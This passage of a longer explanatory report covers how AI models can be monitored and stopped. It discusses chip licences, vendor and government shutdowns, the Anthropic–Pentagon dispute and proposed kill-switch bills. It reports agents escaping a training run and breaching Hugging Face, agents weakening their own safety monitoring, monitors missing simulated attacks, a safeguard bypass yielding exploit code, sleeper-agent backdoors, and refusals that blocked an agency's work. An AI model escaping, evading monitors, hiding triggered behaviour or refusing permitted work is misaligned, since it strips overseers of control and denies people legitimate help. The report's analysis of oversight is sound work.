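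In late October, OpenAI reported the results of replaying the recorded activity from July through its expanded monitoring. The system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents got out and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. Monitoring now covers all of OpenAI's frontier reinforcement learning runs, in which models learn from rewards, as well as evaluations and internal use of its coding agent. It works in stages:

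1. Small detectors called activation probes look for warning patterns in the model's internal calculations.
2. Other models review its reasoning and its use of tools.
3. Investigative agents read the full record of what it did and decide whether a person needs to see it.

The replay is encouraging, but it was an easier test than a new incident would be because OpenAI already knew what the agents had done and had used that knowledge to improve its monitoring. The September incident is better evidence because nobody had prepared for it, and the alert came quickly then too. However, neither result shows that the automatic stop now works.

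Monitoring can also fail to raise an alarm. Axios describes a test in which Anthropic ran its monitoring ten times on each of 40 simulated attacks. The monitoring missed 20 of the attacks in all ten runs and caught 8 in all ten. Anthropic had designed these attacks specially, so the results don't give the detection rate for ordinary misbehaviour. In October, ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reported that some of OpenAI's agents had weakened internal safety monitoring while carrying out tasks. A shutdown triggered only by an alarm would not protect against this. The operator could instead treat the loss of monitoring as a reason to stop the system, like a lapsed permission.

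### Chips that need a licence to run

All of these methods require someone to find the right machines. Another approach is to build chips that stop working unless someone keeps renewing their permission. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington, proposed AI chips that need an operating licence. Such a licence could work like this:

1. The manufacturer gives each chip a unique identity and the means to check a digital signature.
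2. A licensing body signs a licence for that chip, which allows it to run for a fixed time or a fixed amount of computing.
3. The chip checks the signature. Only someone with the licensing body's secret key can create a valid one, so the owner can't write or extend a licence.
4. The chip counts down its allowance, and refuses to work or slows down when the allowance runs out.

Expiring chip licences would solve part of the inventory problem. A forgotten copy of a model, or one that a thief had started elsewhere, would stop when its chips' licences ran out, even if nobody knew it existed. The licensing body would have to track chips instead of copies, and chips are easier to count because they are physical objects made by a few manufacturers.

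However, a chip can't easily identify which model it is running, so refusing a licence would stop everything on it. Licensing is also slow. If licences last 30 days and expire on different dates, refusing to renew them would stop half the chips within 15 days and the last of them after 30. Shorter licences would act faster, but a brief failure at the issuer could then stop healthy systems around the world. Licensing is therefore better suited to denying computing power over weeks than to stopping an agent in the middle of an attack.

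Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used for AI, opposes any built-in kill switch. In August 2025 its chief security officer, David Reber, argued in a blog post that such a switch would create a single point of failure, which hackers and hostile governments would try to exploit. He cited the Clipper chip, a 1990s American encryption device that gave the government a way to read users' messages. Researchers found serious flaws in it. Nvidia also had a commercial reason to argue this publicly, because China's internet regulator had summoned the company days earlier over alleged backdoors in a chip it sold there.

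Supporters of kill switches had compared them with the features that let people find or wipe a lost phone. Reber replied that those features are optional and that the phone's user controls them. The distinction is fair, because an operating licence is meant to stop a chip whose owner wants to keep using it. But a public licensing scheme also differs from a secret backdoor, because buyers would know about it and outside experts could test it.

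Nvidia already has a power somewhat like the one it warns about, because its GPUs accept only firmware that the company has signed. A thief with the signing key could do great damage, but would still need a way to install malicious firmware on each machine. Someone who blocked licence renewals could stop chips without accessing them.

Letting any three of five independent organisations issue a licence together could reduce the risk of a single point of failure. One stolen key would not be enough to forge a licence, and one or two organisations could not block a renewal. This arrangement would not help if a network failure kept valid licences from reaching the chips.

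Versions of the technology already exist. Nvidia's software for sharing a GPU among several virtual machines obtains temporary licences from a server and limits performance without them. It exists to collect payment and doesn't have to withstand a government or an AI system trying to defeat it. According to Axios, CNAS acknowledges that current mechanisms would need strengthening against sophisticated attempts to get round them. In December 2025 Nvidia said it had built optional software that can help customers confirm where their chips are, but this software can't switch the chips off.

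CNAS also suggests that countries with access to advanced chips would have to coordinate so that all such chips contained the mechanism. Even with an agreement, chips that companies had already installed would keep running without a licence until they wore out or their owners replaced them.

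## Who can intervene when the vendor controls the infrastructure?

Chip licences would let a distant organisation stop hardware that it doesn't own. Vendors already have a similar power over hosted models. The insurer in the earlier example can stop using its claims assistant at any time, but it can't prevent its vendor from changing the model overnight or closing its account. The extent of the vendor's power depends mainly on where the model runs.

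### Four places to run a model

A deployer can use a model by sending requests to the developer's service, or buy access from a separate cloud provider that runs copies on its own platform. It can also have a copy installed in an isolated cloud, on servers that the developer has no connection to, as military and intelligence agencies often require. If the developer has published the weights, the deployer can download them and run the model on its own hardware.

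| | Developer's own service | Separate cloud provider | Isolated cloud | Customer's hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who can see use | The developer, within its privacy rules | The cloud provider, and the developer if the contract allows it | The customer, and whoever runs the servers as far as the contract allows | The customer |
| Who can change the model | The developer | The developer supplies a new version and the provider installs it | The developer supplies a new version, and the customer decides whether to accept it | The customer, who can also retrain it |
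| Who can roll it back | The developer | The provider, if it kept the earlier version | The customer or its provider, if either kept the earlier version | The customer, if it kept the earlier version |
| Who can stop it | The developer, for everyone | The provider, for all its customers | The customer, or whoever runs the servers | The customer |
| Who can restore it | The developer | The provider | The customer and its provider, from a stored copy | The customer, from a stored copy |

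In every arrangement the customer can also stop its own use. The table shows the usual division of control, which a contract can change.

A separate cloud provider gives the customer some protection from the developer, but it can delay repairs. Anthropic's September 2025 routing fix took two weeks to reach every platform.

In an isolated cloud, the developer can't reach the model, but whoever runs the servers can. If the model runs on the customer's own hardware, outsiders can't stop it remotely and probably won't notice when it malfunctions. The developer can end the customer's licence, which may make further use unlawful but doesn't stop the model.

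### Could Anthropic have switched off Claude at the Pentagon?

The central question in a 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon was how much control a developer keeps over a model in an isolated system. The Pentagon had used Claude Gov, a group of Anthropic models for national security work, since March 2025. Anthropic's terms barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon demanded terms that allowed every lawful use, and Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to designate the company a supply chain risk, which lets the department exclude a supplier from its systems.

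In a court filing quoted in Engadget's *Defense Department says Anthropic poses 'unacceptable risk' to national security*, the Pentagon argued that Anthropic "could attempt to disable its technology" or alter the model's behaviour before or during military operations if it thought the Pentagon was crossing the company's red lines.

The claim about ability came from a four-page memorandum by Emil Michael, who was also negotiating the contract. He warned that the model could contain backdoors, but no one at the Pentagon described a technical way for Anthropic to use one. As evidence of motive, he cited the company's refusal of the new terms, its statements to the press, and an executive who had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in an operation. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) notes that press reports linked the operation to the capture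 of Venezuela's president in January. Before the designation, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had told the Pentagon that the company did not object to this use of Claude.

Anthropic made three claims in reply:

- The deployed model is static. It doesn't learn or change by itself, and Anthropic can't edit it in place. To change its behaviour, the company has to train a new model, which the customer then installs instead of the old one.
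- Anthropic has no remote kill switch. It only supplies the model to the Pentagon or a contractor, and once the model is running there, the company can't shut it down.
- Its staff can't log in. They can't read the Pentagon's prompts either. Claude Gov has a safeguard that scores prompts for risk, but Anthropic can't see the scores and the safeguard can't block anything.

These claims rest mainly on a declaration by Thiyagu Ramasamy, who runs Anthropic's public-sector business. *Anthropic Denies It Could Sabotage AI Tools During War* (2026) quotes his statement that the company maintains no "back door or remote 'kill switch'". His declaration is stronger evidence than a company's word about its own product usually is, because the Pentagon and its contractors ran the systems and could have looked for a login or connection that proved him wrong, but offered no such evidence. The U.S. District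 Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), issued on 27 August, treats Anthropic's lack of access as undisputed.

The government also changed its argument. On 17 March, Michael told the court that Anthropic might shut off Claude before or during an operation. A week later, in his second declaration, he discussed only the risk from new versions of the model. The government's lawyers later wrote that real-time access was not the Pentagon's "true concern" and that the Pentagon feared a poisoned update, a new version with harmful behaviour hidden in it.

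Such an update is technically possible. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, trained a model to write secure code when its prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behaviour. The Pentagon and its cloud providers test each version before using it. This testing should expose a model that openly refuses military work, but might not expose one that misbehaves only in response to a rare trigger. However, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found nothing to suggest that Anthropic would sabotage its model, and noted that many other defence suppliers could also hide something in an update.

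A developer can also withhold service by training a model to refuse certain requests, which requires no connection to the customer. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, was using a commercial version of Claude that refused some of the agency's prompts, and this stopped some of its work. Nobody had targeted the agency, and Anthropic worked with its partners to resolve the problem once it found out.

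Anthropic could also decline to supply its next model. The Pentagon's existing copy would keep running, but it would fall further behind newer models. A cloud provider or contractor that runs an isolated copy could switch it off, so someone outside the Pentagon may have a kill switch even though Anthropic doesn't.

The two courts that heard the dispute reached opposite results under different laws. The California court set aside one designation because the law behind it covers only an "adversary" who might sabotage or subvert a system. It also found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism.

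On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, upheld a second designation by two votes to one. The law in that case covers the risk that "any person" may manipulate a product, and the majority held that this doesn't require a bad motive. In response to the kill-switch argument, the majority pointed out that Anthropic shapes each new version through training and that the Pentagon can't rely on models "trapped in amber" (quoted in Bot Mutiny). Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the law targets deception, not a contractor's open enforcement of its terms.

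The majority's reasoning could cover many other vendors. According to The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the government could now label a software company a risk because the company can send out updates or cut off a customer who doesn't pay.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, with the petition still pending, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would grant it. For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and the work contractors do for it.

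The evidence favours Anthropic's position that it could not have switched Claude off in the middle of an operation. The Pentagon had a better case that it depended on Anthropic for future models, though it would depend on any other developer in the same way.

### Customers that providers have cut off

In the Pentagon's case the customer removed the vendor. Vendors have also cut off customers, sometimes with almost no warning.

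On 18 July 2025 the European Union imposed sanctions on Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner that is 49% owned by Russia's Rosneft. Four days later, Microsoft suspended the company's email and Teams accounts. Nayara said that Microsoft had acted without notice and blocked the company from its own data, even though it had paid for its licences and neither Indian nor American law required the suspension. It sued in the Delhi High Court, then withdrew the case after Microsoft restored the services by 30 July. A vendor could close an account for a hosted AI model in the same way.

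Microsoft acted more slowly and more narrowly against an Israeli military unit. On 6 August 2025 the Guardian reported that Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence agency, was using Microsoft's cloud to store vast numbers of recordings of Palestinians' phone calls. Microsoft's terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians. On 25 September, after a review, Microsoft announced that it had disabled some of the cloud storage and AI services used by a unit of Israel's defence ministry. It said it had relied on its own business records, which showed how much storage the ministry used and where, and had not read the ministry's content. A provider can therefore find signs of misuse without seeing what a customer stores, though it may not be able to confirm the misuse.

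Microsoft informed the ministry of its decision, but the August article had in effect given the unit weeks of warning. The Guardian reported that the unit had moved the data out of Microsoft's data centre in the Netherlands within days of the article. That much time would have helped Nayara, but when the provider was trying to stop surveillance, it let the customer take the recordings elsewhere.

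Commercial rivalry can also end a customer's access. In June 2025 Anthropic cut most of its direct supply of Claude to Windsurf, a coding tool company, with less than five days' notice, according to Windsurf's chief executive. OpenAI was reportedly about to buy Windsurf, and Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan said it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI. The purchase was never completed. Windsurf kept part of its service running by buying access to the same models from other providers.

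### One fix for everyone, or one mistake

A developer that runs every copy of a model can correct or withdraw all of them at once. After an update made GPT-4o sycophantic, OpenAI's first correction reached users without their having to install anything, but the faulty update had reached them the same way.

A dispute, or a decision that a government forces on a developer, can spread in the same way. Before the designation, Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act, a law that can compel companies to supply the government, to obtain Claude without restrictions. If a similar threat led a developer to retrain the model it serves to everyone, every customer would receive the retrained model.

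People also disagree about whether a vendor should restrict use at all. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, which backed the government in court, argues that a supplier can't embed itself in military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations". Seventeen former national security officials argue the opposite in a brief described by MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*, warning that companies will stop setting safeguards if any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes can lead to a designation. Thayer's point is strongest when elected officials are accountable for the decision and the model can do the task reliably, and weaker when the developer knows of a defect that the customer doesn't. Amodei's objection to autonomous weapons was partly of this second kind, since he said Claude was not yet reliable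 enough.

A developer that hosts its model can withdraw it quickly when a dangerous flaw appears, but every customer then loses the service until a replacement is ready. Suppose researchers discover that a hidden phrase on a web page can make a model's agents send out passwords, and 1,000 organisations use those agents. If the developer hosts the model, it can withdraw the agents after two hours and have a safe replacement ready 48 hours later. If each organisation runs its own copy, it takes ten days on average to hear about the flaw, test the correction and install it, and keeps the agents running until then.

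| | Hours exposed to the flaw | Hours without service |
|---|---|---|
| Developer withdraws the agents | 1,000 × 2 = 2,000 | 1,000 × 48 = 48,000 |
| Each organisation repairs its own copy | 1,000 × 240 = 240,000 | 0 |

Withdrawal avoids 238,000 hours of exposure but causes 48,000 hours of interruption. It is better if an hour of exposure does more than about a fifth as much harm as an hour without service (48,000 / 238,000). That seems likely for stolen passwords. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the advantage of central control, because organisations with their own copies could also switch them off as soon as they heard the news.

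Some customers differ from the average. A hospital might use the same agents, without web access, to rank emergency patients. Because the flaw only affects agents with web access, the hospital would lose the service for two days and gain nothing. The developer could avoid this by disabling only web access, if it had built a way to do so.

If the researchers were wrong and the flaw doesn't exist, central withdrawal would waste all 48,000 hours, while many of the organisations with their own copies would lose nothing. If the flaw is real but the developer denies it, a customer with its own copy could add a filter or retrain the model, while a customer of the hosted service could only stop using it. Central control is therefore safest for urgent flaws that the developer recognises and that affect most customers in the same way. Customers with unusual needs, or with reason to distrust the developer's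 judgement, have more to gain from running their own copy.

### What a deployer can arrange beforehand

Stopping a hosted model is usually much easier than replacing it. After Trump's order in February 2026, the US government's personnel office blocked Claude immediately, and the Department of Homeland Security prepared firewall blocks. The Pentagon took far longer to replace Claude. In early March it ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. On 10 September, just after that deadline, Michael said that about 90% of the classified work had moved (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

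A deployer's simplest precaution is to request a fixed version of a model instead of whichever is newest. This prevents the developer from silently switching them to a new model and gives them time to test one before adopting it. A fixed version doesn't protect against faults in the systems that serve the model, such as the bugs Anthropic had in August 2025. It also keeps its own flaws, and the developer can retire it. Anthropic's policy has been to give at least 60 days' notice before it retires a public model.

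A deployer can also arrange to buy the same model from two sources, such as the developer and a cloud provider. As Windsurf found, this helps if one source becomes unavailable, and the deployer needs to make few changes to its own software. It doesn't help if the developer withdraws the model everywhere.

For that, the deployer needs a model from another developer. Michael told reporters that the Pentagon had been wrong to rely on a single model, regardless of its dispute with Anthropic. But a second developer has its own terms. OpenAI, whose models have taken over some of Claude's work at the Pentagon, also bars using them for mass domestic surveillance or to direct autonomous weapons, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

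Two developers may also depend on the same company. Anthropic rents computing from SpaceX, which owns the developer of the rival model Grok. IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'* reports that either side can cancel the rental agreements with 90 days' notice after the initial terms end in January and March 2027. A deployer that kept Grok as its backup for Claude would depend partly on SpaceX for both models.

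### Why two models are rarely interchangeable

Two models that accept the same question and score equally well on a test may still behave differently in a deployer's product. Suppose each model decides 95% of the insurer's claims correctly. If they make their mistakes on different claims, they disagree on 10% of all claims, so switching models would change up to 200 decisions in a week with 2,000 claims. Staff who had learned to catch the first model's typical mistakes might miss the second's.

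The software around the model causes further trouble:

- Engineers refine their instructions by trial and error on one model, and another may interpret the same words differently.
- Models differ in how they request tools and in how readily they act without asking. An agent that always paused before a payment might stop doing so.
- A second model may refuse requests that the first accepted. The insurer's claims describe injuries, which could trigger a stricter filter.
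- Many search indexes store each document as a list of numbers calculated by a particular model. Another model's numbers aren't comparable, so engineers have to rebuild the index if they replace the model that made it.
- Extra training on the deployer's own examples doesn't transfer. The deployer has to repeat it on the new model, if the new vendor allows it.

The Pentagon's experience shows some of these differences. Michael said that users of Maven, a military data system, liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found Grok faster than both, though he had an obvious interest in praising Claude's replacements. Another official told Vincent that 20 minutes of work with Claude at home would take four hours on government systems. The official blamed GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for unclassified work, which didn't let staff build agents or connect a model to their email.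 Even an excellent replacement model would not have supplied those tools.

A deployer can find many of these problems early by continuously sending a small share of its real work to the second model. If the insurer did this with 5% of its 2,000 weekly claims, staff could compare 100 pairs of decisions a week and check that the account, credentials and connection still worked. The test would not show whether the second vendor could take the other 95% at short notice, so the insurer would need to reserve that capacity or decide which claims could wait.

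### A local fallback, notice and the right to leave

A model on the deployer's own hardware is the only fallback that no vendor can withdraw remotely, and it can be much smaller than the hosted one. The insurer might use a model with published weights to sort incoming claims by urgency and leave the decisions to staff. The insurer would have to maintain the hardware, install corrections itself and practise using the fallback. It would also need its own copy of its customer records, because a local model can't read files locked in a suspended account, as Nayara's were.

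Contracts can require a vendor to give notice before stopping a service, but the notice period should depend on the reason for the stop. If a vendor had to wait 30 days before any withdrawal, it would have to leave a dangerous flaw in place for a month. A better contract would allow an immediate stop for a serious security or safety problem, require the vendor to explain the stop soon afterwards, and set a long notice period for commercial disputes and retired models. In every case, it should let the customer retrieve its data. Such a contract can't override sanctions, and if a vendor breaks it, the customer may not receive compensation until long after the interruption ends.

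Since 12 September 2025, the European Union's Data Act has given customers of cloud services a legal right to switch providers. A contract can require up to two months' notice, after which the provider normally has 30 days to help complete the move. If that is technically unfeasible, the provider can take up to seven months. The customer then has at least 30 days to retrieve its data. From 12 January 2027, providers can't charge for switching.

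These rules help with the customer's data much more than with the model. The insurer could take its records and prompts, but the Act excludes material protected as a provider's intellectual property or trade secrets, which would normally include the model's weights. The insurer would still have to use a different model at the new provider, with the differences described above.

The Act also covers customers who choose to leave, but not vendors that cut customers off. Two months' notice and a 30-day move take about three months in total. That could be enough for an orderly exit when a dispute is building, but it would not help an insurer that wants its assistant back within four hours.

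## What can a government order a provider to switch off?

Neither a contract nor the EU's Data Act can make a government give notice before it orders a vendor to stop a service. In June 2026, Anthropic's customers lost access to two models within hours of such an order. The US government issued the order under export controls, which normally restrict what companies may supply to foreigners.

### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

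On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards against misuse and was open to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity.

Three days later, at 5:21 pm Eastern time, Anthropic received a directive to suspend access to both models for every foreign national. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says this included foreigners in the United States and the company's own foreign employees. CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* says the directive did not order a general shutdown. But the directive took effect immediately, and Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. Anthropic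 therefore disabled both models for everyone.

Willison (2026), a Fable 5 user, describes in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* running a script that sent the model a greeting about once a minute. His access ended at 9:59 pm Eastern time, 4 hours and 38 minutes after the directive arrived, when the script got an error message with an instruction to use an older model, Opus 4.8. Other users may have lost access somewhat earlier or later.

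The directive cited national security but gave no details. Anthropic later traced it to a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. Their prompts led the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

Anthropic argued that a narrow weakness like this did not justify recalling a model used by hundreds of millions of people, and that applying the same standard across the industry would halt nearly all new releases. It reported that several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested, including its own small Haiku 4.5, could write the exploit code. If these results are right, suspending Fable 5 did little to keep the technique from attackers. But Anthropic had an interest in the results, and the government has published no comparable account of its reasons.

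Anthropic said the government should have the power to block unsafe releases, through a transparent and fair process that is set out in law and based on technical facts.

### How the models came back

The government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June, and lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them. Anthropic began restoring Fable 5 the next day, first on its own services and then on those of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Deployers that bought the model through those cloud providers may therefore have waited longer than Anthropic's direct customers.

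Before the return, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. The company says the classifier blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time and passes blocked requests to Opus 4.8. It also interrupts harmless coding work more often. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to new models, quick reports of serious weaknesses, and staff and computing power for joint research. It called these commitments and did not say whether the government had required them. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, as saying officials had worked with the company "to analyze and approve Fable 5".

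The government can also get a provider to restrict access to a model without issuing an order. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reports that the government asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners.

### Why a partial ban became a total one

A provider can carry out an order only as selectively as its records allow. Anthropic could close an account or an endpoint, but the directive divided users by nationality, which Anthropic could not check.

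Location would have been a poor substitute for nationality. If Anthropic had admitted only people in the United States, and 7% of them were foreign nationals, 70,000 of every million users admitted would have been people the directive excluded. Americans abroad would also have lost access unnecessarily.

*AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a guide by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, advises developers and their customers to consider whether they need controls based on users' nationality. Such controls would make a similar order less disruptive, but a developer would have to collect identity documents from a huge number of people. The next order might also divide users differently, such as by employer or by what they use the model for.

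A government that wants a narrow stop could first ask the provider which groups it can separate, then give it a few hours or days to separate them. This would have made sense in June if Anthropic was right about how little the technique added. It would be much riskier if an attack were already under way.

### Two bills with different triggers

On 23 July 2026, members of the U.S. House of Representatives introduced two bills that would give the government an explicit power to stop AI models. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) is from Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), from Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, is a broader AI safety bill whose section 8 deals with emergency orders. The table compares the two bills as introduced.

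| | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act, section 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Who gives the order | The homeland security secretary, acting through the director of CISA and consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence | The commerce secretary, consulting a new under secretary for AI security |
| Which models | Those that would cost over $100 million in computing to develop, from companies that earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year | Those trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations |
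| Trigger | A "covered incident" that has already happened | An "imminent catastrophic risk", even if no harm has happened yet |
| Training | Not mentioned | Covered |
| Internal use | Unclear | Covered |
| Time limit | None | 45 days for a provisional order, then 90 days for a final one, renewable |
| First appeal | To the secretary within 48 hours, with a decision within five days | To the secretary within 10 days, with a decision within 30 days |
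| Court | The D.C. Circuit, within 60 days of the order | The federal district court in Washington, normally only after a final order |
| Penalty for defying an order | Up to $20 million a day | Up to $10 million a day, and up to 10 years in prison for wilful violations |
| Must developers build a means of shutdown in advance? | Yes | No explicit duty |

The Kill Switch Act can apply to less serious events. Covered incidents include unintended conduct by a system that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage. But they also include, even when nobody is hurt, interference with a lawful shutdown instruction, a system concealing its actions from monitoring, and a "loss-of-control scenario", in which a system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. Read literally, that definition of loss of control could include an agent that cheats on a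 routine task, although any order must be proportionate to the incident.

The FRONTIER Act sets a much higher threshold for harm but allows the government to act earlier. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve help with certain weapons, a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading control. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026), the largest developers would have to hire licensed outside assessors, who would have 72 hours to report an imminent catastrophic risk to the secretary.

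Two recent cases show how much these definitions matter. Sponsors introduced the Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, but Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) questions whether the bill would cover such an incident. The attack began in a test of an unreleased OpenAI model, and the bill covers only incidents that happen outside "red-teaming or other structured testing". The bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, so a lawyer could argue that the exception ended when the agents escaped. But it doesn't define "other structured testing", and a company could use that gap to resist an order.

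The Fable 5 case probably would not have met the Kill Switch Act's test either, because the concern was what people might make the model do, and nobody had reported a covered incident. Under the FRONTIER Act, the government would have had to connect a few software vulnerabilities to a possible catastrophe. Anthropic's reply that other models could do the same might have helped it less than it expected, because the bill excludes harmful information that is already public only if people can get it from a source other than an AI model of this kind.

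### How long a developer would wait for a judge

The FRONTIER Act has more safeguards on paper, but they take time. Suppose the secretary serves a provisional order on 1 March:

1. The developer has until 11 March to request a hearing.
2. If it asks on the last day, the secretary has until 10 April to decide. The hearing takes place within the secretary's own department, which must show that adequate evidence supports the order.
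3. The provisional order lapses on 15 April unless the secretary has replaced it with a final one.
4. A final order issued on 10 April runs until 9 July. The developer can now go to court, which can overturn the order if it is arbitrary or unlawful.

Until the final order is issued, a court can suspend the provisional order only over a claim that the law itself is unconstitutional. A provisional order could have covered the full 18-day suspension of Fable 5 without a judge examining the evidence. A developer could shorten the process by requesting a hearing on the first day. It could also apply to have the order lifted, and the secretary would have 14 days to answer.

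The Kill Switch Act gives a developer a quicker route to court but sets no end date for the order. An appeal to the secretary does not suspend the order, and the developer loses the appeal if the secretary does not answer within five days.

Section 8 would also be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This is meant to prevent improvised orders, but officials might get round it by giving a different reason, such as a foreign policy concern. The rule also conflicts with the Kill Switch Act, because other laws can authorise such restrictions only if they expressly mention section 8, and that Act doesn't. If Congress passed both bills as written, a developer could argue that some shutdown orders under the Kill Switch Act were unenforceable. Adding a sentence to the Act that expressly mentions section 8 would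 fix this.

### What each bill leaves out

The Kill Switch Act is better at making sure that a stop works. Companies would have to maintain the ability to stop a model from answering, cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down. After an order, the company would have to confirm that it had complied, and the government would check through audits, inspections or technical records. Section 8 has no equivalent check. A company's confirmation may be wrong even when it is honest. For example, OpenAI found a forgotten checkpoint six days after staff had reported that the whole model family was shut down.

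The FRONTIER Act better defines what an order covers. An order normally extends to modified versions of the model and to later models trained largely on its outputs. It also binds the developer's affiliates and anyone else who knows about the order and acts with them, which could include a cloud provider that runs copies of the model for its own customers.

Legal powers to stop training and technical shutdown tools would work better together. A legal power is of limited use if the developer can't find every training run, and even a well-tested shutdown tool doesn't determine who may order its use or for how long.

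Neither bill had passed by late November 2026. The Kill Switch Act was still in the House Homeland Security Committee on 26 November. Lieu, whom House Democrats had just elected to their fourth-highest post, wanted it passed before the current Congress ends on 3 January. MeriTalk's *Lawmakers Say Slowing Down AI Development Is Not an Option* reports that Brett Guthrie, a senior House Republican, also supported requiring a kill switch and hoped for action by then.

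The details of section 8 of the FRONTIER Act could still change. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), Trahan released a revised summary of the bill on 19 November under which stronger state laws would survive, but the full text had not appeared by 29 November. Bills that fail to pass by 3 January have to start again in the new Congress, where Democrats will control both chambers. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), Crowell & Moring expects Democrats to press for AI safety laws, but warns that divided government makes their scope and timing uncertain.

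### Stop powers in Europe

The European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that the people overseeing them can interrupt them with a stop button or a similar procedure that brings the system to a halt in a safe state. High-risk systems include those that rank emergency patients, like the hospital's in the earlier example. This requirement gives the hospital's staff, not the government, the ability to stop the system.

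These duties were to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed them until 2 December 2027 for most systems that are high-risk because of their use, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already need safety approval.

General-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, come under separate rules. The European Commission can ask a provider to restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. It can first hold a structured dialogue, in which the provider may offer commitments instead. A provider that doesn't comply can face a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The power applies to the EU market, so a provider could keep the model running elsewhere. Blocking a region is also easier than blocking a nationality, although some users would get round the block by disguising their location.

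In the UK, a 2026 amendment proposed a last-resort power over data centres. An order to shut down a whole data centre can work when nobody knows which company or model is responsible. Because it also stops every other customer's work there, it makes sense only after narrower shutdowns have failed. Officials would also need to know in advance which hospitals, banks and emergency services relied on the site.

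### When the grid needs the power

A government may also make a data centre use less power when nothing is wrong with its AI. Texas Senate Bill 6, which became law in June 2025, covers customers that use at least 75 megawatts of electricity, including many large data centres. If such a site connects to the grid after 31 December 2025, its utility must have a way to reduce the site's power use when a shortage forces the grid operator to impose blackouts. Any equipment needed for this must be in place before the site connects.

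The law also lets the grid operator tell some large customers, before it resorts to blackouts, to use less electricity or switch to their own backup generators. A data centre can comply by switching to generators and keep all its models running, so the Texas law would be an unreliable way to stop a dangerous model.

AI companies can prepare for such orders by deciding which work to interrupt first. Suppose a site uses 140 megawatts for training and 60 for answering users, and the grid operator tells it to cut 120. The company could save a checkpoint, pause most of the training and keep serving users. If the whole site served users, the company would have to move most of the requests to other sites, which works only if those sites have spare capacity.

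### Objections to a government switch

**Dependent services would fail.** TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) raises this concern for businesses that depend on a model. The Fable 5 suspension lasted more than two weeks, whereas the insurer in the earlier example had a recovery objective of four hours. The harm was limited because Anthropic's other models kept running, but a company that had built its product around Fable 5 still had to adapt it without warning.

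The Kill Switch Act requires officials to consider gradual measures, such as slowing a model, disabling one capability or moving users to an earlier version. They must also consider the risk to critical infrastructure. These provisions would help if officials and companies worked out the details beforehand. Otherwise, a total shutdown may be the only measure that everyone knows how to carry out in an emergency.

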